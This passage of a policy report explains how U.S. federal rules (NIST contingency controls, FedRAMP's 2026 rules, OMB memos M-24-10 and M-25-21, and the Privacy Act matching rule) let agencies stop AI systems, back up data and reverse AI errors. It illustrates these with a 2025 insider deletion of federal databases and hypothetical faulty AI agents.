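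On a wide reading, it does, because a system that produces wrong records has failed at its job even if it never stops running. NIST's inclusion of data in a known state supports this reading, since it would have little purpose if only working machinery mattered. NIST also says agencies should coordinate contingency plans with insider threat plans, among others, so it expected some of the harm to come from people with legitimate access.

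On a narrow reading, the three words cover only events that stop a system working or let an intruder in. NIST's examples for contingency training fit this reading better: cyberattacks that disable websites, ransomware, hurricanes, and hardware or software failures. The recovery objectives also fit it better, because they measure downtime and lost data, and an agent can mislabel several hundred cases without causing either.

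The narrow reading seems more natural for quiet errors, though an agency could reasonably adopt the wide one. The choice mostly affects planning, because CP-9 has no such trigger and requires backups on either reading. On the wide reading, the agency must also have a way to return to a known state after an agent's mistake, and a deadline for doing so. An agency can remove the doubt by listing mass errors by authorized accounts as an event in its contingency plan.

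### The deletion of about 96 databases in February 2025

One case shows how much backups can undo when someone with a working account does the damage. On February 18, 2025, a contractor that hosted data for federal agencies fired two engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Sohaib lost his access at about 4:50 p.m., but Muneeb was still connected, and at 4:56 he blocked other users from one agency's database and then deleted it.

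By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, or one every 35 seconds on average. They held investigative files and records of requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public ask for government documents. One was a live Department of Homeland Security database. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases.

The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* records that Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of charges including conspiracy to commit computer fraud, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. That announcement also reports the deletion of about 96 databases, though over "several hours."

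The Justice Department didn't say in any of these documents whether anyone recovered the data. It didn't name the contractor either, but The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* identified it as Opexus, citing Bloomberg. A year after the deletion, Senate HELP Committee chairman Bill Cassidy (2026) was still asking Opexus whether it had recovered the databases. He also noted that the company was FedRAMP-certified.

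Opexus restored the General Services Administration's (GSA) databases from a backup made on February 14, according to a letter from the National Archives (2025), which oversees federal records. Anything entered between that backup and the deletion was permanently lost. GSA reported losing FOIA requests, correspondence and final responses created on February 18, along with system audit logs. The original documents requested were safe in other systems.

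The gap was four days, compared with at most about one day under the Department of Education's usual schedule. It covered a weekend and a federal holiday, which probably limited the damage to office work, but the public can file requests on any day. *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal, quotes several agencies as saying they lost the requests filed during a four-day window that began on February 14.

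Other agencies did better, partly because they had the information elsewhere. The Export-Import Bank initially lost tracking data for 12 requests. The National Archives (2025) found that Opexus recovered most of it and the bank re-entered the rest from its own systems. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, lost four requests. Its caseload was small enough for staff to recreate them from personal knowledge, according to Fischer (2025), the government's acting chief records officer. The Internal Revenue Service told the National Archives (2025) that it had lost no records.

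Restoring the service could take much longer than restoring a few records. Claims Journal reported that the outage at the Export-Import Bank affected all requests submitted between February 18 and March 18. An agency in that position depends on its contractor's recovery plan as well as its own. The CP-2(7) enhancement would require the agency to coordinate the two plans, but no baseline includes it.

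Two-person approval for deleting backups, under CP-9(7), would not have saved the live databases because it covers only backups, but it can help protect the copies needed for recovery. GSA recovered most of its data because the February 14 copy survived, and someone who can delete 96 databases in under an hour may be able to delete their backups too.

The deletion would trigger CP-10 on either reading, since it caused an outage and a fired employee was inside the system. The deletion was also obvious within hours and had a known start time, so technicians knew any earlier backup was clean. If Muneeb Akhter had altered a few entries in each database, the agencies might have kept working for weeks while every new backup copied the false entries.

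## What does FedRAMP require of cloud services, and what is left to the agency?

Senator Cassidy pointed out that Opexus, the contractor whose fired engineer deleted about 96 federal databases, was FedRAMP-certified. Certification shows that a provider has met FedRAMP's security rules, but it doesn't guarantee that an agency will get lost data back. The 2026 rules require most certified providers to plan and test the recovery of their own services, but providers set most of the numbers, such as how often they make backups. The agency is usually responsible for correcting wrong records, with whatever help its contract provides.

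### Four classes and two routes

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24, 2026, and plans to keep them in force until December 31, 2028. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) explains that Classes A to D replace labels based on FIPS 199 impact levels. For providers that follow NIST's controls, Classes B, C and D replace the Low, Moderate and High baselines. But *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, describes the class as the level of assurance that a provider commits to giving, so an agency still has to rate its own system and decide which class is good enough for it.

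Class A is the entry level. According to FedRAMP (2026), a provider can qualify with a recent assessment under another scheme, such as SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial audit. The provider must also address seven of FedRAMP's security indicators. One covers logging changes, but none covers recovery. The earlier assessment may have covered backups, but the agency would have to read the report to find out.

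Providers choose between two routes to certification. On the Rev5 route, named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a provider documents how it meets each NIST control in its class's baseline. On the 20x route, the provider shows that its service meets a set of Key Security Indicators, short statements of the results FedRAMP expects. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP cut the indicators from 60 to 46.

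FedRAMP intends 20x to replace Rev5. It will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, according to its *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026). Existing Rev5 certifications will probably end by 2029, though FedRAMP has not set a date.

The new rules take effect in stages:

| Stage | 20x | Rev5 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers may adopt the rules | July 4, 2026 | July 4, 2026 |
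| New certifications must follow them | July 4, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Existing certifications must follow them | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Grace period ends | First independent assessment started after January 1, 2027 | First independent assessment started after January 1, 2027 |

The grace period lets many providers wait well past January. A provider that starts its yearly assessment each November could keep its old arrangements until November 2027. FedRAMP's June notice set a slightly earlier cutoff, the first assessment "completed" after January 1, but the rule now uses "started," so an assessment that runs from December 2026 to February 2027 would not end the grace period.

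During 2027, then, an agency may be using some services that follow the old backup requirements and others that follow the new ones.

### Rev5 no longer sets a backup schedule

Until 2026, FedRAMP filled in many of the blanks that NIST leaves in its controls. *CP-9 System Backup (L)(M)(H)*, a copy of the older baseline from the cloud management company Cloudaware, gives the values for backups. Providers had to make incremental backups every day and a full backup every week. They also had to keep at least three copies, one of them online, or provide an equivalent alternative. The provider still decided which parts of its cloud environment needed backups.

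FedRAMP's spring 2026 proposal for the contingency planning controls would have left those assigned values unchanged. But in June, FedRAMP announced that it was removing the vast majority of its assigned values from every Rev5 baseline. It now assigns no backup frequency under CP-9. Each provider must state the values it uses, and FedRAMP and agencies can review them.

FedRAMP gave two reasons. The values it set pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products, and providers treated each minimum as a target. If FedRAMP required a task every 30 days, providers documented a 30-day interval even when their commercial service did the task daily.

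That is a fair criticism of the old approach, and the new documents may describe real practice more accurately. But the change also removes a minimum requirement. A provider that makes one backup a week can now document a weekly schedule, and an agency that doesn't notice could lose almost seven days of work. An agency that needs daily backups should require them in its contract.

The fixed values didn't guarantee recent backups either. Opexus appears to have held its certification when the baseline required daily backups, yet the GSA backup it restored was four days old.

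FedRAMP still defines two recovery times, but it leaves the numbers to the service level agreement between the provider and the agency. CP-2(3), which applies to Classes C and D, requires a plan to resume work within a set time after an emergency. CP-10(4), which applies only to Class D, sets a time limit for restoring components.

The agency can therefore negotiate these times, but it has to read the agreement closely. A promise of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, but it doesn't set a deadline for the provider to restore a damaged database that is still online.

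FedRAMP also leaves the NIST control CP-12 out of every class, so a provider would have to adopt it voluntarily. Under CP-12, a system enters a restricted "safe mode" when it detects conditions chosen in advance. This could limit the damage from a faulty AI agent. For example, a provider could set a database to become read-only after one account changes 500 records in a minute.

### What 20x requires for recovery

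On the 20x route, a provider needs evidence that it continues to meet each indicator. Class B providers should have at least one automated check per indicator. Class C providers must have two and Class D providers four. Class C providers must also supply at least six months of past results, and Class D providers 18 months.

Four indicators deal with recovery. FedRAMP's *Recovery Planning* (2026) asks the provider to:

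- define its recovery time and recovery point objectives, and keep reviewing them;
- keep checking that its recovery plans match those objectives;
- keep checking that its backups match them too;
- keep testing its ability to recover from incidents.

The indicator requires recovery objectives to fit "the provider's business needs and capabilities" but doesn't mention the agency's needs. A provider might decide that losing 24 hours of data is acceptable, while an agency using the service can tolerate losing only four. The provider would still meet the indicator, and the agency would have to notice the gap and either pay for better protection or keep its own copies.

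The testing indicator looks stronger than CP-4, its Rev5 equivalent. A tabletop exercise can satisfy CP-4, but 20x requires the provider to test its *capability* to recover, which a discussion would hardly show. For a Class C or D service, one suitable automated check would be a scheduled job that restores the latest backup to an empty server and confirms that the application starts. FedRAMP doesn't say how often providers must run these tests.

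### Why redeployment makes rollback easier

Another four indicators cover changes. Under FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026), providers log and monitor changes to their service, automate testing throughout deployment, and keep reviewing whether their change procedures work. They also make changes by redeploying version-controlled resources instead of modifying live ones, "wherever reasonable."

Suppose a service runs on 40 servers and an engineer needs to change a security setting. The direct method is to log in to each server and edit the setting. The engineer might miss two servers, and a colleague might later change three others to fix a separate problem. After a year of such changes, nobody knows exactly how each server is set up, so nobody can be sure of restoring them all to their earlier settings.

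With redeployment, the work goes like this:

1. The engineer edits a file that describes how every server should be set up. A version control system saves the new file and keeps the old one, with a record of who made the change and when.
2. Automated tests check the new version.
3. A deployment tool builds 40 new servers from the file, sends users to them and shuts down the old ones.
4. If the new servers misbehave, the engineer selects the previous version of the file, and the tool builds 40 servers from that.

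AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this approach immutable infrastructure because nobody alters a server once it is running. Rolling back uses the same steps as an ordinary release, so a team that releases software every week regularly practices most of the rollback process, though CM-2(3) doesn't require that practice.

Redeployment has limits. The indicator doesn't specify how long to keep old versions, and a provider can argue that redeploying a particular component isn't reasonable. Changes to a database's structure can also keep an old version from working. If a new release replaces one "name" field with separate fields for first and last names, the old release may be unable to read the records. The provider would then have to convert the records back or design each release to work with both formats.

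### When a provider must tell agencies about a change

Cloud providers used to need government permission for significant changes to their services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could send notifications instead. The Consolidated Rules make these notifications mandatory for Classes B to D, but Rev5 providers have a grace period until June 1, 2027.

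The timing depends on the type of change, and FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives examples of each:

| Type of change | Examples | When the provider notifies agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches; performance tuning; updated firewall rules | No notice needed |
| Adaptive | Updates with known breaking changes; adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
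| Transformative | Replacing a critical outside service; adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | At least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 before, and within 5 after finishing and after verifying the change |

A provider's notification of a change must include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a plan and timeline, and an analysis of its business or security impact. FedRAMP doesn't require the provider to explain how it would reverse the change, but the provider may include that information. An agency that depends heavily on the service should probably ask for it.

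FedRAMP has no separate category for rollbacks, so the provider has to classify a rollback like any other change. Replacing a faulty patch with the previous version would often be routine. Moving a large amount of federal data back to an old data center would probably be transformative, and the provider would normally have to wait 30 business days first.

The provider may make any significant change during an emergency or incident, then send the notices and complete the assessment afterward. This allows a fast rollback, but it can surprise the agency. If agency staff have adapted their own software to the new version of a service, a sudden return to the old version could break that software.

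Under these rules, agencies cannot veto a provider's changes. FedRAMP can require a provider to delay changes or get approval for them, but only as part of a corrective action plan or another agreement. An agency that objects can complain, rely on its contract or stop using the service.

These rules also affect agencies whose AI agents use a provider's model. When a provider adds a model to an approved AI service, it may notify agencies two weeks after finishing the change, which is too late for them to test the model before an automatic switch to it.

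FedRAMP gives no example of a provider retiring a model. One of its tests for a transformative change is whether customers must do something new or significantly different to meet their responsibilities. A retirement that forces agencies to rebuild and retest their agents could qualify, in which case the agencies would get about six weeks' warning.

Agencies may also need change notices later to trace a fault, and providers must keep 12 months of them available. Providers also issue quarterly reports, which must list transformative changes and any reported incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary. Providers normally send no notice of routine patches, so if one caused the fault, the agency would have to ask the provider to check its change log.

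### The provider's platform and the agency's records

Suppose an agency keeps its workplace inspection reports in a certified cloud service. At 9 a.m. the provider releases an update with a fault that marks every new inspection as "passed." The provider notices at 11 a.m. and redeploys the previous version, and by 11:20 the service works normally again, well within any likely recovery deadline. But the 130 inspections entered that morning are still marked "passed," including those of workplaces that failed.

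The provider may have a backup from 2 a.m., but it won't contain the morning's reports. If several agencies share the database, restoring that backup would also erase the others' work. The practical solution is for the provider to list every report saved between 9 and 11 so inspectors can correct them from their notes. The contract determines whether the provider has to produce that list.

The agency's position is weaker if its own software marked the inspections as passed. The provider's service never failed, so the provider has nothing to recover. As far as the provider can tell, an authorized customer edited its own data.

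Responsibility for setting up backups of the agency's data varies by service. In an older Rev5 template, FedRAMP had providers mark each control as their own responsibility, something for the customer to configure or provide, or shared. A separate workbook, which FedRAMP (2026) now keeps only for reference, set out the division for the whole service.

A Secure Configuration Guide replaces that workbook, and providers have more freedom in how they write it. FedRAMP also plans to work with agencies to develop standard baselines that clearly separate the provider's responsibilities from the agency's. Until then, an agency should check the provider's guide for information on backups and get a written answer if the guide is unclear.

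What the agency must do depends largely on what it rents. If it rents a database and runs its own application, it will often have to switch on the backups itself. Cloudaware links CP-9 to checks on whether point-in-time recovery is on for a database table and whether a storage area keeps earlier versions of files, settings that only help if they were turned on before the mistake.

If the agency rents a finished application, such as a case management website, the provider usually controls the backups, and the agency may be unable to restore its own records without the provider's help. The agency is still responsible for the system under Circular A-130, so before signing, it should find out how far back the provider can restore data and whether the provider can restore one customer's records separately.

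### AI agents inside a certified service

FedRAMP's change management indicators, recovery planning indicators and notification rules have no separate requirements for AI agents. The two AI examples in the notification rules concern models and capabilities that a provider adds to its service. How the rules apply to an agent therefore depends largely on who supplies it.

If the provider builds an agent into its service and the agent handles federal data in a new way, the addition would probably be a transformative change, and agencies would get at least 30 business days' notice. Redeployment also suits this kind of agent because the provider could restore the agent's instructions, tools and permissions together from one set of version-controlled files, though the agent's memory would need separate backups.

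If the agency connects its own agent through an ordinary user account, the provider hasn't changed its service, so it has nothing to announce. The indicator on logging changes doesn't help much, because it covers changes to the service, not edits to a customer's records.

The most relevant Rev5 safeguards are the access controls in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*. For Classes C and D, AC-6 limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access they need for assigned tasks. That wording fits an AI agent well. AC-2(12), which applies to the same classes, requires monitoring accounts for unusual activity, but NIST leaves the definition of "unusual" blank.

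These controls would help if an agent that answers questions about inspections suddenly tried to delete inspection records. They would help less with an agent that records inspection results, because it needs permission to enter "passed," and entering that for a workplace that failed would look like normal activity.

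## When must a person be able to stop or review an AI decision?

FedRAMP's access controls can't distinguish an AI agent that wrongly marks unsafe workplaces as "passed" from an ordinary user, so somebody has to notice the mistake and have the power to step in. NIST's default controls rarely require agencies to provide that power. OMB's M-25-21 requires human oversight and a chance of review, but only for high-impact AI, and it doesn't require an agency to reverse what the AI has already done. An older law on computer matching protects some people better, because the agency must check its facts and give them a chance to object before it acts.

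### The few NIST controls on stopping a system

Five entries in SP 800-53 come close to a stop button or an override. Only one of them is in a baseline.

| Control | What it requires | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10(1) | Let authorized people override the checks on chosen inputs, and log each use | No | No | No |
| SI-17 | Carry out set procedures when chosen failures occur | No | No | No |
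| CP-12 | Enter a restricted safe mode when the system detects chosen conditions | No | No | No |
| SC-24 | Fail to a chosen state, preserving chosen information | No | No | Yes |
| IR-4(5) | Be able to disable the system automatically after chosen security violations | No | No | No |

The manual override in SI-10(1) applies only to input validation, the checks that software runs on what people enter. For example, a form might reject a birth date that would make an applicant 112 years old. If the applicant really is 112, a supervisor can use the override to accept the date. SI-10(1) doesn't give anyone a way to reject a decision the software has made.

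The other four are fail-safes that mostly work without a person. SI-17 has the agency list possible failures and what should happen after each. NIST's example of a failure is lost communication between critical components, and its suggested responses range from shutting down processes to doing nothing. SC-24, the only one of the four required by default, governs the state a high-impact system is left in when its components fail, which doesn't include cases where an agent runs smoothly but makes bad decisions.

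IR-4(5) could cover more than its wording suggests. In its non-binding discussion, NIST counts serious software errors as security violations if they could harm an agency's work or endanger people. An agency could therefore set its system to shut down when an AI agent makes such an error. It would first have to find a way to detect these errors automatically, and shutting down the whole system would also stop everyone's legitimate work.

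The most practical way to stop an AI agent is probably to disable the account it uses, through ordinary account management. AC-2 covers disabling accounts at every impact level. For moderate- and high-impact systems, AC-2(3) requires the agency to disable accounts that violate its policies within a period it chooses. An administrator can cut off an agent that has its own account in a minute or so, but if the agent uses an employee's account, the employee loses access too.

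### How OMB's requirements changed in 2025

OMB's AI memoranda deal with human intervention more directly. The Biden administration's M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divided the AI uses it regulated into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" and applied some protections only to rights-impacting uses. OMB Director Russell Vought rescinded it in April 2025, and its replacement, M-25-21, has a single "high-impact" category.

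| Subject | M-24-10 (rescinded) | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Identify any decisions or actions the AI may not take without additional human oversight | Ensure oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable" for the use |
| Fail-safe | Required for those decisions and actions when immediate human intervention isn't practicable | Required for high-impact AI "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
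| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Opt-out | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Notice to individuals | When AI is likely to affect them, and after an adverse decision by rights-impacting AI | Only in pilots, when possible |
| AI that breaks the rules | Stop using it from December 1, 2024, until it complies | Safely discontinue it; agencies had 365 days to comply |

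### Oversight and fail-safes

M-24-10 required agencies to decide in advance what an AI could not do alone. A benefits agency, for example, could have let its model approve claims on its own but not deny them. Each agency set its own limits, and the phrase "any decisions or actions" left room to conclude that none were needed, but the agency still had to consider the question. M-25-21 drops this requirement and calls for oversight that suits the use.

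M-25-21 kept the word "intervention," which is probably the best argument that it requires an override. A supervisor who can watch a model but can't stop it or change its decisions can't intervene. But the memo doesn't define "suitable," so an agency could argue that checking a sample of decisions each week is enough for some uses.

The fail-safe requirement became broader and weaker. M-24-10 required a fail-safe when an action needed human oversight but nobody could intervene in time. Suppose an agency had identified opening a dam's gates as such an action, and its AI system opened them within two seconds of detecting high water. The agency would have had to provide a fail-safe because nobody could have stepped in that quickly.

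M-25-21 requires an agency to have a fail-safe for any high-impact AI use, even when a person would have plenty of time to act, unless building one is impracticable or inconsistent with the agency's existing practices. The second exception is odd because an agency that has never built fail-safes could cite that history as a reason not to start.

In a footnote that appears in both memos, OMB doesn't ask for human approval when a safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm, because requiring approval would defeat the mechanism's purpose. The agency must still decide how to oversee the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

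Agencies must also train the people who operate high-impact AI. OMB previously said this training should combat automation bias, the tendency to favor a computer's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. M-25-21 still requires training in how to interpret and act on the AI's output, but it doesn't mention automation bias. This omission is unfortunate because the ability to override an AI is of little use if the operator always agrees with it.

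### Review, notice and opting out

Unlike M-24-10, M-25-21 extends human review and appeal to safety-related uses. It also lets agencies adapt an existing appeals process. But it doesn't define "timely" review or require the agency to suspend a decision while a person reviews it, so someone who loses a monthly payment may have to manage without it until the appeal ends.

M-24-10 required agencies to create another form of human oversight when the law or practical obstacles ruled out an appeal. M-25-21 has no equivalent requirement, so if an agency decides an appeal isn't "appropriate", the review clause doesn't require it to offer an alternative.

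The loss of individual notice may matter more. Under M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. Agencies could delay the notice in some cases, such as during an active criminal investigation.

Other laws fill part of this gap. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency that denies a written application to give prompt notice and briefly state the grounds, but the agency doesn't have to mention AI. An applicant might receive a letter citing "insufficient work history" and appeal by sending more pay slips, when in fact a model misread the ones she had already sent. She could learn from the agency's public inventory of AI uses that it has such a model, but not that the model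 handled her application.

M-24-10 also let people opt out of rights-impacting AI in favor of a human, where practicable. Agencies didn't have to offer the opt-out for AI used only to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or support criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could waive it if a human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency. M-25-21 has no general opt-out.

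### Stopping AI that breaks the rules

Under M-25-21, agencies had 365 days from April 3, 2025, to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact AI that doesn't meet them. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, and the oversight and appeals described above.

This requirement applies only when safeguards are missing, so a model with complete paperwork can make many mistakes without triggering it. An agency must stop using a model that has no impact assessment, even if the model is accurate. Elsewhere in the memo, Vought requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't performing at "an appropriate level," as judged by the agency, and to stop using AI if they can't properly reduce its risks.

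M-24-10 similarly required agencies to stop using AI "as soon as is practicable" if its risks remained unacceptable. M-25-21 sets no timing for that case. Neither memo requires an agency to practice switching the AI off, though a sudden shutdown could leave an office without enough staff to do the work by hand.

### Which AI counts as high-impact?

All the M-25-21 protections above depend on the high-impact label, which is separate from a system's FIPS 199 security rating. A system can be rated high under FIPS 199 without containing any AI, and high-impact AI can be part of a database rated moderate.

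The test has two parts. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
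- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information.

M-25-21 also lists 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, robots that could seriously injure people, risk assessments in law enforcement and immigration, decisions about federal benefits, fraud detection in government services, and federal hiring. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary of each of these decisions, as far as the law allows.

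Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that OMB dropped election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent from the earlier list. OMB also dropped emotion detection and child custody recommendations. These uses can still be high-impact if they meet the two-part test, but agencies no longer presume that they are.

For every category, M-25-21 also changed the presumption from covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, as in M-24-10, to covering AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. A model that supplies one of five scores in a loan decision might significantly influence the outcome without being a principal basis for it.

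### When a person adopts the AI's work

Vought states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the label simply by having a person sign off. But he also accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result. The difficult cases are those where a person reads the AI's output and then makes the final decision.

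In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies in a memo that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, described the memo as help for "overly cautious" agencies.

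Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. He told FedScoop that an AI system's summaries and recommendations would probably strongly influence who gets hired, yet agencies wouldn't have to apply the minimum safeguards.

OPM's reading fits the memo's text, but it depends on the official doing an independent review. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an AI tool ranks them. Reading every application would take ten hours, even at two minutes each. If the official reads only the top 20, nobody has reviewed the other 280. The ranking is then clearly a principal basis for rejecting them, so OPM's reasoning wouldn't exempt that use.

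Human review can take a tool out of the high-impact category, and M-25-21 then no longer requires the agency to ensure human oversight of it. If managers later cut the time for each review, the reason for the exemption disappears, but somebody has to notice and reclassify the tool. The chief AI officer may reclassify it at any time.

### What else falls outside the rules

M-25-21 excludes rule-based software, including robotic process automation such as a program that copies figures from one form to another. But the memo covers functions that are "reliant on AI," so an agency can't avoid it by attaching a simple script to an AI model. If a model labels a claim as suspicious and a script then suspends the payment, the suspension relies on the model, so the memo should cover it.

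The exclusion for common commercial products is less clear. Vought borrows a statutory definition of "AI system" that leaves out everyday products with AI inside them, such as word processors and map navigation. However, the memo's scope and its high-impact test use the term "AI," which is defined separately and has no such exclusion. The better reading is that whether a use is high-impact depends on the job the AI does. If a caseworker uses a word processor's AI feature to correct her spelling, the use isn't high-impact. If she asks it which of 40 loan applicants to reject and follows its answer, the use probably is high-impact.

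Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies also report consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI products.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. People who may interact with the AI must have notice and a chance to opt in or out, when possible. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot could affect thousands of applicants if the agency considers that limited.

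The chief AI officer can also waive individual practices, such as the fail-safe or the appeals process, for a particular AI application. The officer must find in writing that following the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

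### Halting the AI, reviewing a case and reversing the damage

Suppose an agency lets a fraud-detection model suspend disability payments. Between Monday morning and noon on Thursday, the model suspends payments to 1,200 people. A supervisor then discovers that it has been flagging anyone who recently changed banks.

The supervisor can halt the model, which protects everyone it would have flagged on Thursday afternoon, but the 1,200 people still have no payments. M-25-21 supports halting the model by requiring human intervention and a plan to discontinue poorly performing AI.

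The agency can also review individual cases. If 60 people appeal and staff restore their payments, payments to the other 1,140 people remain suspended. Some of them may not know they can appeal, or may assume the agency has found a real problem. M-25-21 requires access to human review, when appropriate, but an agency that upholds one appeal doesn't have to look for other people affected by the same error.

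To reverse the damage, staff would have to find all 1,200 suspensions, separate any real fraud from the mistakes, restore the wrongly suspended payments and pay what people missed. Neither M-25-21 nor the memo it replaced, M-24-10, requires this. M-24-10 called for human consideration and a "potential remedy" when an individual contested a decision.

M-25-21's monitoring clause is the best argument for a duty to reverse AI decisions. Agencies must look for adverse impacts, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights laws, and "implement appropriate mitigations." An agency could reasonably treat repaying 1,200 people as a mitigation. But the clause mainly concerns the AI's performance and security, so fixing the model for future cases would probably satisfy it. The clause also calls for traceability "where possible," which would at least help staff find the people affected.

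M-25-21 applies only to AI functionality, not to whole systems, which also makes a broader reading difficult. The agency may have to switch off the model, but the suspended payments are records in a payment system. Once the model is off, the security controls and the program's own laws govern how those records are corrected. Those laws may well require the agency to pay people what it owes, whether or not AI caused the error.

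### The older rule for computer matching

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1988, when agencies were using computers to compare lists of benefit recipients with other records. It added a rule to the Privacy Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a(p), that requires agencies to check a match before they act on it.

Suppose a federal agency compares its benefit rolls with a state's wage records and finds that a recipient seems to have $9,000 in unreported earnings. Before it can cut her benefits because of the match, it must:

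1. Independently verify the information. Where relevant, this includes the amount of money, whether she actually had access to it for her own use, and when she had it.
2. Send her a notice with its findings and tell her that she can contest them.
3. Wait for the response period set by the program's statute or regulations to end. If the program has none, the agency must wait 30 days.

The earnings might belong to someone else who used her Social Security number. Under this rule, she can explain that while her payments continue, whereas under M-25-21 the agency could stop the payments first and offer a human review afterward.

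The rule has two main exceptions. First, an agency's Data Integrity Board, which oversees its matching programs, can excuse independent verification if the information is very likely to be accurate and is limited to people's identities and the benefits another agency has paid them. The agency must still give notice and wait. Second, an agency may act sooner if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

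The matching rule applies whether or not the software counts as AI, so it can cover a simple script that compares two lists, which M-25-21 excludes. But it covers only certain comparisons, mainly those used to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover money paid under them, along with some that use federal personnel or payroll records. It generally doesn't cover a benefits agency that compares only its own records. Nor does it apply when an AI model denies a claim after reading only the applicant's file, because that isn't a match. The Privacy Act also protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

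Verification wouldn't catch every mistake either. In the earlier example, the benefits agency might have obtained the tenant's income from another agency's records, and staff could have verified it correctly but still compared it with the mistyped limit. The notice and the 30-day wait would have helped her more, because she could have objected before her payments stopped and she missed her rent.

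The statute also doesn't explicitly require a person to do the verifying. Congress presumably assumed in 1988 that a person would, but an agency might now use a second AI system to investigate. That system couldn't just reread the matched records, because the agency must investigate and confirm the specific facts about the individual.

### M-25-21 after the September 2026 order

OMB doesn't appear to have amended or replaced M-25-21 since President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, on the term "Super Intelligence." *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order leaves earlier documents unchanged unless the government modifies them later. M-25-21 also has no expiration date.

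OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers the purchase of large language models. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, which must give staff who use the models a way to report outputs that violate the memo's principles. This reporting channel is not for people affected by a decision. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB provides otherwise.

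A new definition of AI could matter more than the new name. The order gave the president's science adviser until November 28 to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. Schlangen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Has a New Name*, warned that this definition could leave out ordinary government algorithms, because the order describes frontier systems that do much more than automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence." He wants the White House to publish a table of every law, memo and contract clause the definition would affect, and to preserve existing oversight with a savings clause.

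The proposal can't narrow M-25-21 by itself. Congress would have to amend the 2019 act that supplies the memo's definition of AI, or OMB would have to rewrite the memo. If either adopted the narrower definition, the model that suspended 1,200 disability payments could fall outside M-25-21, since detecting fraud is a discrete task. The matching rule would still apply if the model flagged cases based on a covered comparison of records.

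## Do agencies follow the AI-use rules, and who can enforce them?

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document that they had implemented its minimum practices for high-impact AI. Some agencies met the deadline. Others published incomplete records, removed the high-impact label from their tools or published no update for months. Inspectors general and congressional auditors can expose these gaps, but the officials best placed to switch off a system usually work for the agency that uses it.

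### What the inventories show

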